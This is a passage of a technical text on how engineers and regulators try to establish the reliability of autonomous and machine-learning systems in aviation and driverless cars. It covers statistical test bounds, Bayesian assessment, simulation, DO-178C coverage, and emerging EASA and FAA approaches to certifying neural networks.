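This is the 95 per cent upper bound. For 500 hours it is 0.006 failures per hour, or one failure in about 167 hours. The same rule works for landings or test images if she counts trials instead of hours.

The bound means that if the true failure rate were that high, a test of this length would reveal at least one failure 95 times out of 100. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

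After 500,000 flight hours without a loss, the rule gives an upper bound of 6 losses per million hours. That is 60 times the risk the expert accepted, which was one loss in 10 million hours.

The target for airliners is much lower still. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the most frequently quoted requirement as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Supporting that figure would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. The requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate, by a calculation they cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure excluded software faults, but they thought it unreasonable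 to exempt software when engineers quantified every other risk.

#### What the rule assumes

The rule treats each hour as an independent trial. Five hundred hours over one calm bay in one week are not independent, because whatever made the first hour easy made the others easy too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that successive decisions by one vehicle may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, deal with this by letting the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

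The rule also assumes that service conditions will match test conditions and that nobody changes the software. Both assumptions cause serious problems for autonomous systems, so they are discussed separately below.

Finally, somebody has to notice the failures and record what kind they were. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can stop a driverless car from carrying out a planned manoeuvre. It can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger. Four "failures" logged in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who tries to be cautious with a log that doesn't separate the two can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

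### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, made the classic argument against relying on testing alone in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With ten thousand copies running together, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

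One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing bugs reduced one program's chance of failing on each input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed.

Testing faster than real time can help when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can run each test input in a tenth of a second, the whole test takes 16 days. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it this way saves little time. A person or another program must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

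An attractive shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output, but the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, two of them would fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one programmer's version gets wrong is more likely to cause a failure in the next programmer's version. The same problem probably affects learned functions. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures of landing sites may both miss a wire that rarely appears in them.

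Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They calculated that if an observer starts with practically no opinion about a system and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, she should believe it has a one in two chance of running for another *t* hours without one. To have even odds on a billion hours without a failure, she would need to see it run that long without one first, or have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

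They accepted that very reliable software exists. American telephone switches were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this because many switches had run for a long time, and a certifier needs to know how reliable an aircraft's software is before the aircraft enters service.

#### Targets that testing can reach

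These arguments apply to extremely low failure rates, but many useful targets allow higher ones. NAVAIR's target for its second category of uncrewed aircraft is at most one loss in 10,000 flight hours. About 30,000 flight hours without a loss would support that target, and ten aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, could fly those hours in three years. Ashmore, of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that engineers who could measure it but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

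Designers can also rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry against assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety equipment must supply the rest of the protection. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a test rig can provide.

Civil aviation's software guidelines specify good practice and documentation instead of numerical requirements. According to a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote from the guidelines, the drafters examined methods for estimating the probability of software errors and did not trust any of them enough to set such requirements.

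### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a new system already, because they have analysed it, tested its parts and built similar things before. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the operating record. They start with a prior distribution, which is how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and update it with the test results.

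Few engineers can honestly state a whole distribution. If they choose a convenient curve instead, its shape may add assumptions that nobody has justified. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring less information from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to driverless cars. The assessor states only how confident she is that the rate meets an engineering goal, and how low the rate could possibly be. Infinitely many distributions fit those statements, so the method finds the one that leaves her with the least confidence after the test and reports that level of confidence.

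When there have been no failures, the worst case is easy to describe. If the system meets its goal, it only just meets it. If it misses, its rate is barely above the limit she wants to rule out, because a much worse system would probably have failed during the test. Let *θ* be her prior confidence, *ε* the goal, *p* the limit and *n* the number of clean miles. Her final confidence is then at least

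*θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]*

Take *p* as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2013, and let the goal be 100 times lower. To reach a final confidence of 95 per cent, the fleet must drive this far without a death:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
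| 95 per cent | None |

The simple 3/*t* rule requires 275 million miles, so an assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure needs about three-quarters less driving. The saving comes from her prior confidence. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no test at all, and the argument then depends entirely on her reasons for being sure.

A single death would undo the saving. A car that met the goal would cause, on average, fewer than 0.01 deaths in 69 million miles, so one death would be strong evidence that the car being assessed did not meet the goal. By the same worst-case reasoning, the assessor who started 90 per cent confident would end less than 16 per cent confident.

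Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simulation, from checks on a simple backup system, and from how often similar claims have turned out to be true. For the last source, Littlewood and Strigini give a formula: if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the probability that the next attempt will succeed is *(n + 1)/(n + 2)*. Eight successes out of eight would justify 90 per cent confidence. But the assessor would have to know that all eight systems were at least 100 times better than human drivers, which would take billions of miles to establish. Without such a record, the 90 per cent is an expert's opinion, and Colson and Cooke found that most of the experts they studied were not statistically accurate.

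The method also fails to make the one-in-a-billion claim practical to test. Under the same assumptions, it reduces the 3 billion hours to about 750 million, or 86,000 years for one aircraft.

### What driverless cars have shown

Cars are a good test case for these ideas because people drive so far and crash so often that the human record is fairly well measured. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that record. The last column of the table gives the distance needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars are better than human drivers if they really are 20 per cent better.

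| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a rate no higher than the human one | Miles to show a 20 per cent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, detecting a halving of the injury rate would take about 16 million miles, but detecting a halving of the death rate would still take about 1.1 billion.

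Companies' early mileage totals were far below most of these figures. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and was involved in 11 crashes. Two caused injuries, none caused deaths, and four were serious enough for a report to California's motor vehicle department. Those four amount to about 308 crashes per 100 million miles, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 788. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or perhaps 382 including unreported ones, so the fleet may have crashed more or less often than human drivers do.

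Researchers at Virginia Tech compared the same fleet with human drivers in 2016. According to Kalra and Paddock, the researchers found that the cars might have fewer crashes that only damaged property, but could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

By 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. Average human drivers would have about 38 reported crashes, 15 reported injuries and 0.2 deaths over that distance. A record of that size can reveal a large difference in crashes or injuries, but it provides almost no evidence about deaths.

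Those totals are now old, and a larger fleet can provide stronger evidence. But even 100 million miles without a death would only put the upper bound at 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would drive that far without a death about one time in three.

#### Choosing the human drivers to compare with

The human rate is also uncertain, and it changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that many minor crashes go unreported, and that the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A driverless car that matched the 1994 rate would have had a much higher death rate than human drivers did in 2013.

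The choice of comparison can make a fleet look safer than it is. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers by the person who wrote the book *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, mentions comparisons that count only crashes in which the car was mostly at fault, or only paid insurance claims. Others compare driving in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones.

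An invented example shows how that last comparison misleads. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes per 100 million miles on dry roads and 400 on snow, and do a tenth of their driving on snow. Their average is 130. A driverless fleet that drives only on dry roads and has 115 crashes per 100 million miles looks 12 per cent safer than human drivers, but its crash rate is 15 per cent higher than theirs on dry roads.

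According to the same post, a good overall rate can hide a shift in risk from one group to another. A fleet might protect its passengers well but hit more pedestrians. Regulators would need a separate rate for each group, and each of these is based on fewer crashes than the overall rate.

Developers have nearly always tested their cars with a trained person ready to take over, so the crash rate of a supervised fleet describes the car and driver together. Companies have also published how often their drivers take over, and the number usually falls as the cars improve. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody should extrapolate that trend to make a safety claim. The number could also fall because the company chose easier roads or because its drivers had come to trust the car too much.

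### Updates and easy hours

Developers change autonomous software often, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier driving. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software. Applied strictly, this rule resets the count to zero after every update. A fleet that had driven 69 million miles without incident would have to start again if its developers retrained the network that recognises pedestrians.

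The strict rule accounts for the risk that a fix can introduce a new fault, though it seems wasteful because most updates are meant to fix something. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better. Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds shows how dangerous a small change can be.

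Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise in which the assessor states how confident she is about the relation between the old and new failure rates. If she is 90 per cent sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old, she can carry over part of the old version's record. But if she assumes the worst about the remaining 10 per cent chance, her confidence in the new version cannot exceed 90 per cent until it has driven some miles itself, however far the old version drove.

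A developer could also argue that a simple, unchanged backup system keeps the whole vehicle's failure rate steady while the learned parts change. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a reasonable first approximation, but caution that a new version of the learned software may fail in new ways that the backup has no record of catching.

Changing a system's environment has the same effect as changing its software. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that no method can convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Suppose an autonomous helicopter flies 10,000 hours without a failure, 100 of them in fog. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 per 10,000 hours overall, but 3 per 100 hours in fog. If the Navy sends the helicopter somewhere foggy, it has to use the second figure, which is 100 times weaker.

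Operators collect most of their hours in easy conditions, because those are safer and cheaper. Their total hours can therefore grow for years while they gain almost no evidence about hard cases.

### Counting the conditions

It would help to test every kind of condition on purpose, but there are too many. Here is a coarse list for an autonomous helicopter that has to choose a landing spot:

| Condition | Settings | Combinations so far |
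|---|---|---|
| Surface: grass, sand, snow, tarmac, rock | 5 | 5 |
| Light: day, dusk, moonlit night, dark night | 4 | 20 |
| Air: clear, haze, rain, dust | 4 | 80 |
| Wind strength: light, moderate, strong | 3 | 240 |
| Wind direction: ahead, behind, left, right | 4 | 960 |
| Slope: flat, gentle, steep | 3 | 2,880 |
| Weight: light, medium, heavy | 3 | 8,640 |
| Obstacle: none, person, vehicle, animal, wire | 5 | 43,200 |

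At ten landings a day, one landing in each combination would take almost 12 years. A single landing shows very little, however. To show that the helicopter fails in no more than 1 per cent of landings in each combination, the test team would need about 300 landings without a failure in each one. That is nearly 13 million landings, which would take about 3,500 years. One more condition with three settings would triple the number of landings.

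The real categories are finer than these. Salako and Muhammad describe one "operational slice" for a driverless car as a city junction with traffic lights, by day, on a dry road, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. The same junction at a speed just above that range is a different slice.

Test teams don't try every combination. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a US Air Force handbook, recommends design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for choosing a small set of tests that reveals as much as possible. A few dozen landings could include every *pair* of settings in the table, such as dusk with sand or snow with a vehicle. This works well if faults depend on only one or two conditions at a time. It would miss a fault that appears only when a wire hangs over grass at dusk in haze, unless the team happened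 to fly that case.

For most machines, an engineer can use test results to infer how the machine will behave under conditions between those tested. Littlewood and Strigini observed that even conventional software often lacks the smoothness this inference requires, because it can fail on a particular combination of events rather than under too much load.

A programme office can shrink the table by narrowing the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. If the helicopter lands only by day, in clear air and on flat ground, the 43,200 combinations fall to 900. The same amount of evidence can then cover much more of the table, but the Navy gets a less useful helicopter, and something has to stop it from landing outside those conditions.

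### Simulation as a source of hours

Simulation seems to solve the shortage of operating hours. By 2020, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. A simulator can also produce a scene such as a wire over grass at dusk as often as needed, without risking injury.

#### Searching for failures

If engineers simulate ordinary operation, most of the simulated time passes without incident, just as real time does. They can learn more from each simulated hour by making dangerous cases more common and then correcting the results for the added frequency, a method called importance sampling.

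Imagine that a person walks onto the landing zone in 1 real landing out of 10,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 landings in which it always happens, and the helicopter fails to abort in 20 of them. Its failure rate in that situation is 2 per cent, so this hazard adds

*0.02 × 1/10,000 = 2 failures per million landings*

To see 20 such failures with people appearing at their natural frequency, they would have to simulate 10 million landings.

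When engineers don't know which conditions are dangerous, they can use a program to search for them. The cross-entropy method, which Salako and Muhammad list among the ways to speed up testing of driverless vehicles, runs a batch of random cases and keeps the ones that came closest to disaster. It then draws the next batch from similar conditions and repeats the process. For the landing system, the program might measure the smallest distance between the rotor and any obstacle. After a few rounds, most of the cases it generates could have low sun, a strong crosswind and thin wires, even though nobody programmed it to treat these conditions as dangerous.

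A search like this is good at finding faults for the developers to fix. If it finds none, the system may be safe, or the search may have covered the wrong cases. Turning the results into a failure rate also requires real data, because a simulator cannot measure how often people walk onto landing zones. If this happens once in 500 landings rather than once in 10,000, the failure rate in the example is 20 times too low.

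When a safety pilot interrupts a landing, engineers can also replay the recorded flight in simulation and let the software continue without the pilot, to see whether the aircraft would have crashed. Salako and Muhammad describe similar work with driverless cars, including models of how other road users might have reacted. They caution that the result is plausible rather than definite, because it depends on the model.

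#### Checking a simulator against reality

Engineers can check a simulator by reproducing real flights in it. They fly an approach, enter the same wind, weight and terrain into the simulator, and compare the results. For an autonomous landing, they need to compare the helicopter's path, the camera images and the software's decision. The path might match to within a foot while the simulated grass looks so unlike real grass that the network treats it differently. The comparison should use flights that the simulator's builders didn't use to tune it, because the simulator will match the ones they did use.

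The 3/*t* rule applies to these checks as well. Suppose the software makes the same decision in the simulator as it did in each of 60 real landings. The simulator could still be wrong in up to 3/60, or 5 per cent, of landings of that kind. In the worst case, each of those errors would hide a real failure. A million simulated landings without a failure would reduce the doubt about what happens inside the simulator, but only more real landings, or a good physical argument that the simulator is accurate, could reduce that 5 per cent.

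Livermore and Leonard recommend what the armed forces call live-virtual-constructive testing, in which a real aircraft flies together with people in simulators and computer-generated vehicles. The air, engine and vibration are real, and the test team can add dangerous traffic without endangering anyone. The simulated parts still need to be checked separately.

#### What the simulator leaves out

No amount of simulated flying reveals the effect of something the simulator doesn't contain. A helicopter close to dry ground kicks up dust that can hide the landing zone. If the simulator's builders left out the dust, the software could land perfectly a million times on simulated desert and lose sight of the ground on its first real attempt. Importance sampling would not help, because it can only make events already in the model more frequent.

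The same applies to assumptions about people. A simulation in which every pilot responded to a false MCAS activation within the four seconds Boeing assumed would probably have shown the crew recovering each time. Running it ten million times would not have tested whether real pilots respond that quickly.

Simulator builders can add dust once they know it matters, so the useful evidence is how often real flights still surprise them. A standard statistical method, named after Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next trial brings a new kind of surprise. The estimate is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 200 real landings produced ten surprises of ten different kinds, the chance is about 10/200, or 5 per cent. This assumes that the next landing resembles the earlier ones. The estimate also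 includes only the surprises somebody noticed, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the next one will be.

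## Records of how the software was developed

Testing and simulation cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so civil authorities judge software mainly by how its developers made it. They ask for written requirements, design documents, reviews, test results and a record of how these connect. The main standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards.

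Development records are indirect evidence that software is safe. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium, published *Final Report AFE 87* in 2020, with a project team that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The report explains that a safety assessment contains no figure for software reliability. Engineers estimate how often a pump or an altimeter will fail, but for software they assume that careful enough development has kept out any design error that could cause the hazard being assessed. AVSI considers these methods very effective for conventional software. This is the industry's opinion of its own practice, though the airliner safety record is consistent with it.

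### From a hazard to a list of tasks

Engineers first list the ways a function could fail and what each failure would cause. If the height-hold mode switches off with a clear warning, the crew fly by hand and the effect is minor. If the aircraft instead descends gently towards the sea at night with no warning, everyone on board may die. The worst credible outcome determines the severity class, which determines the assurance level and the number of objectives the developer must meet.

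| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | DO-178C objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount |
| None | E | 0 | No set amount |

At the higher levels, someone other than the author must also do more of the checks. Engineers assign a level to the whole function and then to each piece of software and hardware in it. A piece can have a lower level than the function if an independent part of the system would contain its failure.

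Every later step depends on that first judgement of severity. An assumption like Boeing's, that pilots would respond within four seconds, makes a failure look less severe, so the process requires less work on the software.

The military equivalent is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's system safety standard. It has four severity categories. The worst, "catastrophic", covers any death or a loss of at least $10 million, so it can include the loss of an expensive uncrewed aircraft even if nobody is hurt. Engineers also place the software in one of five categories according to how much control it has. The highest is for software that operates hazardous equipment when no person or other system could intervene in time. The standard calls this category "autonomous", but it includes even a simple timer that meets those conditions.

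Severity and control together give a criticality index, which determines the "level of rigour", meaning the tasks the developer must complete. The table leaves out a fifth index, for software with no effect on safety.

| Index | Example | Work required | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could kill, though there is time to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
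| 2 | Could injure severely, though there is time to intervene | The same without analysis of the code | Serious |
| 3 | Could injure slightly, with no time to intervene | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Negligible harm, with no time to intervene | Safety testing | Low |

The height-hold mode has an index of 1 even with a pilot watching it. The last column shows how serious a risk an official would have to accept if the developer left the work unfinished.

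### One requirement, from text to test

Suppose the height-hold mode has to command a climb when it can no longer hold height safely. An invented version of the records might run like this:

1. **System requirement:** The height-hold mode shall not fly the helicopter into the sea.
2. **High-level software requirement:** While the mode is engaged, the software shall command a climb if the radar altimeter has failed or the measured height is below 50 feet.
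3. **Low-level requirement:** Set `climb` to false. Then set it to true if `engaged` is true and either `altimeter_failed` is true or `height` is less than 50.
4. **Code:** `climb = false; if (engaged && (altimeter_failed || height < 50)) climb = true;`
5. **Test:** With the mode engaged and the altimeter working, a height of 49 feet produces a climb command and a height of 50 feet does not.

In the code, `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". A low-level requirement has to be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

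A reviewer follows the links from each requirement to check that it has code and a test, and from each line of code to check that it serves a requirement. A line that serves none might be left over from debugging, and she would ask the developer to remove or justify it.

These records cannot show that the requirement is right. If 50 feet leaves too little room to climb, the documents will be consistent and the helicopter will still hit the water. AVSI notes that the software standard assumes that the requirements are correct. MCAS shows the danger, because it responded to the false reading as its designers intended.

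### What structural coverage measures

After running the tests, engineers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests exercised. The table of assurance levels lists how much coverage each level requires. The differences between the levels are easiest to see with an example of a mistake in the code.

Suppose the programmer typed `&&` instead of `||`. The software now commands a climb only if the altimeter has failed *and* the height reading is below 50 feet. At level C, the tests must run every statement. A single test does that, with the mode engaged, the altimeter failed and a reading of 40 feet. The faulty program passes this test because it correctly commands a climb.

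At level B, the tests must make each decision come out true at least once and false at least once. The engineers add a test with the mode switched off, and the faulty program correctly does nothing, so it passes again.

At level A, the engineers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The technical name is modified condition/decision coverage. Four tests are enough for this decision:

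| Test | Mode engaged | Altimeter failed | Below 50 feet | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Climb |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No climb |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No climb |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Climb |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the mode is engaged, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the altimeter has failed, and tests 3 and 4 only in the height. The result differs within each pair. The faulty program fails tests 1 and 4, so the engineers find the mistake.

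Running four tests instead of all eight combinations of three conditions doesn't save much, but as few as 11 tests can achieve this kind of coverage for ten conditions, which have 1,024 combinations.

Coverage also reveals code that no test has reached. This happens when a test or a requirement is missing, or when the code isn't needed. According to AVSI, tracing and coverage together support the claims that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else.

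### Where the chain breaks for a learned function

The top and bottom of the chain still apply to the neural network that finds the drogue, the refuelling basket, in a camera image. At the top, engineers can require the software to report the drogue's centre to within 10 centimetres at distances of up to 20 metres, and they can test that. At the bottom, once the weights are final, a programmer can check that the aircraft's computer calculates *f(x; w)* correctly, and DO-178C applies to that program as it stands.

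The FAA's 2024 strategy document, *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, describes a neural network as taking the place of the lower-level requirements. The designer did not derive the network from the higher-level requirements, so nobody can confirm by reasoning that it satisfies them.

An engineer who tried to write the missing requirements would soon get stuck. She might begin with "the drogue is a pale ring", but the drogue looks dark with the sun behind it, and it doesn't look like a ring when half of it is outside the picture. She would have to define each exception in terms of pixels, and those definitions would need exceptions too. AVSI raises the same problem for recognising a pedestrian or a car. If someone could write a complete set of rules for such a task, a programmer could code them, and the developer would have much less need for a network.

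No requirement corresponds to a particular weight. If a weight is 0.37, changing it to 0.36 might slightly shift the position calculated for each of thousands of images, and small changes to other weights might cancel the effect. A reviewer who wants to know why the weight is 0.37 can learn only that it had that value when training ended.

#### Why coverage stops being informative

The program that runs a network repeats a few operations many times. A typical unit, or neuron, calculates

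*h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)*

where the *x* values are its inputs and the *w* values and *b* are numbers set by training. A single image sends numbers through all the neurons. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, put it, one test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

Coverage would be the same if somebody replaced every weight in the network with a random number. The program would be identical, but the positions it reported would be useless. The mistake in the height-hold program was in the code that coverage examines, whereas the mistakes that matter in a network are mostly in the weights.

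A stricter measure could treat each neuron as a decision and require some tests in which its output is zero and some in which it isn't. But the network's answer depends on which neurons are active together. AVSI mentions an experimental collision-avoidance network with only 300 of these neurons. They have 2^300 possible on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. Many of those patterns can never occur, but a few hundred tests would still sample almost none of the rest.

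#### Effects on the rest of the safety assessment

The loss of confidence in the software also weakens the case for redundant computers. Aircraft often carry two or three computers running the same program, so one can fail without harm. This protects against broken hardware, and AVSI explains that authorities accepted it partly because they assumed the program itself was good enough. Two computers with the same weights will misread the same image in the same way.

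Engineers also study the effects of each way a part can fail. The FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned function's abnormal behaviour in advance. They can still ask what would happen if the reported position were wrong by a metre, but they have less basis for saying when or how often that error would occur.

AVSI concludes that the existing standards are necessary but not sufficient. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that the standards were meant to suit any technology but were written before machine learning was mature.

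Developers can use machine learning without breaking the chain by using it as a design aid, for example to find the best settings for the height-hold mode's control equation. They then put the settings into ordinary software, and engineers check the result by the usual methods. AVSI sees few safety concerns in this. This approach cannot help with the drogue, because there the network itself has to run during flight.

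### The gaps that the profession has named

AVSI's team reviewed more than 150 papers and found plenty of research on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. The team concluded that a training set could not replace a specification, because nobody could guarantee that the set was complete or even representative. It expected that the first neural networks used in aircraft would stop learning before they entered service.

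In 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on AI. The committee's statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), set out what a new standard would have to address. A later presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), summarises the central problem, which is that training produces a design people cannot directly understand, whereas in traditional engineering people design software that others can read and audit.

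Part of the US airworthiness community took up more practical matters at a summit in 2022, held by the AI working group of the National Airworthiness Council. It identified four gaps:

- **Tool qualification.** If developers rely on a tool's output without checking it, they must show that the tool is dependable. The software that trains networks is large, changes often and mostly comes from people who did not write it for aviation.
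- **Graphics processors.** These chips do thousands of calculations at once, which suits neural networks. But computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can give a slightly different answer. It is also hard to prove how long a calculation could take in the worst case.
- **Reuse.** Developers often start from a network that somebody else trained for another purpose, and they may have no records of its data or training.
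- **Reinforcement learning.** In this method, a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a score for how well it does. There is no fixed set of labelled examples for a reviewer to inspect.

The FAA had meanwhile begun work on a less prescriptive approach called Overarching Properties. An applicant would have to show that the intended behaviour is right, that the system does what its designers intended, and that anything extra in it is harmless. AVSI thought these properties suited machine learning well but were no easier to show than before. A European project on the same idea concluded that a safety case might be the best way to argue for them, but industry still has no accepted method for deciding how much confidence to place in such an argument.

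### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed the most detailed alternative, called learning assurance. Engineers often draw traditional development as a V. They go down the left side as they divide requirements into smaller ones, and up the right side as they test the pieces and then the whole aircraft. EASA adds a second V for data and training, and the two together form a W. For the drogue network, the steps would be roughly these:

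1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from the aircraft's, including its accuracy and its operational design domain.
2. They collect and label images, check them against written quality requirements, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose a type of network and record how they will train it and measure success.
4. They train it, using the validation images to compare versions.
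5. They freeze the weights and test the network on images that played no part in training. They also estimate how well it will perform on new images and how much small disturbances affect it.
6. They convert the frozen network into software for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
7. They test it on the aircraft's own hardware and as part of the whole system.
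8. They check the results against every requirement from the first step.

This partly answers two of the summit's questions. EASA prefers applicants to rely little on the training tools and concentrate on the frozen network, so they need to qualify the tools only if they claim credit for them. A network moved to a different computer needs a new analysis because an earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

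The W-shaped process also restores a kind of traceability. After an accident, an investigator could find out which images and settings produced the network on that aircraft. However, knowing how the weights were produced doesn't explain how they work. EASA wants developers to explain a network's behaviour as far as they can, perhaps with a map of the parts of an image that influenced the answer, and expects extra safety measures where they can't.

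### ARP6983/ED-324

The joint committee is turning similar ideas into an international standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. An earlier copy of *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page on the committee's work, gave the standard's target date as the end of 2025. In August 2025, after the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

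The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that don't change in service. Developers may not use it if the hazard assessment requires a level above C. Reinforcement learning won't be covered until a second edition, and the committee's analysis of that gap is due in June 2027.

The limit at level C excludes most of the functions that make an aircraft autonomous. A refuelling network that steers an aircraft into a crewed tanker could kill people, so the failure is catastrophic and the function is level A, unless another part of the system can prevent the collision. The limit is less restrictive for small uncrewed aircraft, where the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could cause a loss of control.

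### Standards first or applications first

Bezzecchi and colleagues say Europe writes its standards first, while the United States starts with applications. EASA classifies AI systems by how much human involvement they require. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A helicopter that chose its own landing spot without human oversight would be Level 3.

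EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, they cover Levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA has also consulted on a draft concept paper, released in June 2026, that extends its technical guidance to Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Concept papers set out what EASA expects of applicants but are not regulations.

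The FAA has not proposed a comparable set of rules. It expects its existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function safely, to be adequate for networks that no longer learn. Each company and the FAA agree on how to show compliance and record the agreement in an issue paper. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses and treats systems that keep learning in service as a research topic.

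Under the European route, a company knows the requirements before it spends money on a design, but regulators have to write them with little experience of real products. The American route gives regulators that experience sooner, but the FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about what it will accept keeps products off the market.

EASA and the FAA differ less in practice. EASA already handles early applicants case by case, through special conditions, and the FAA is helping to develop the joint standard. Both began with frozen networks in less critical roles. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the two agencies to accept each other's findings, since a company might otherwise have to certify the same network twice. The argument is sound, even though all three work for manufacturers that would have to pay for the second certification.

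#### Process or product

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard focuses too much on how developers make a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for measurable properties such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in that error, the effect of small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

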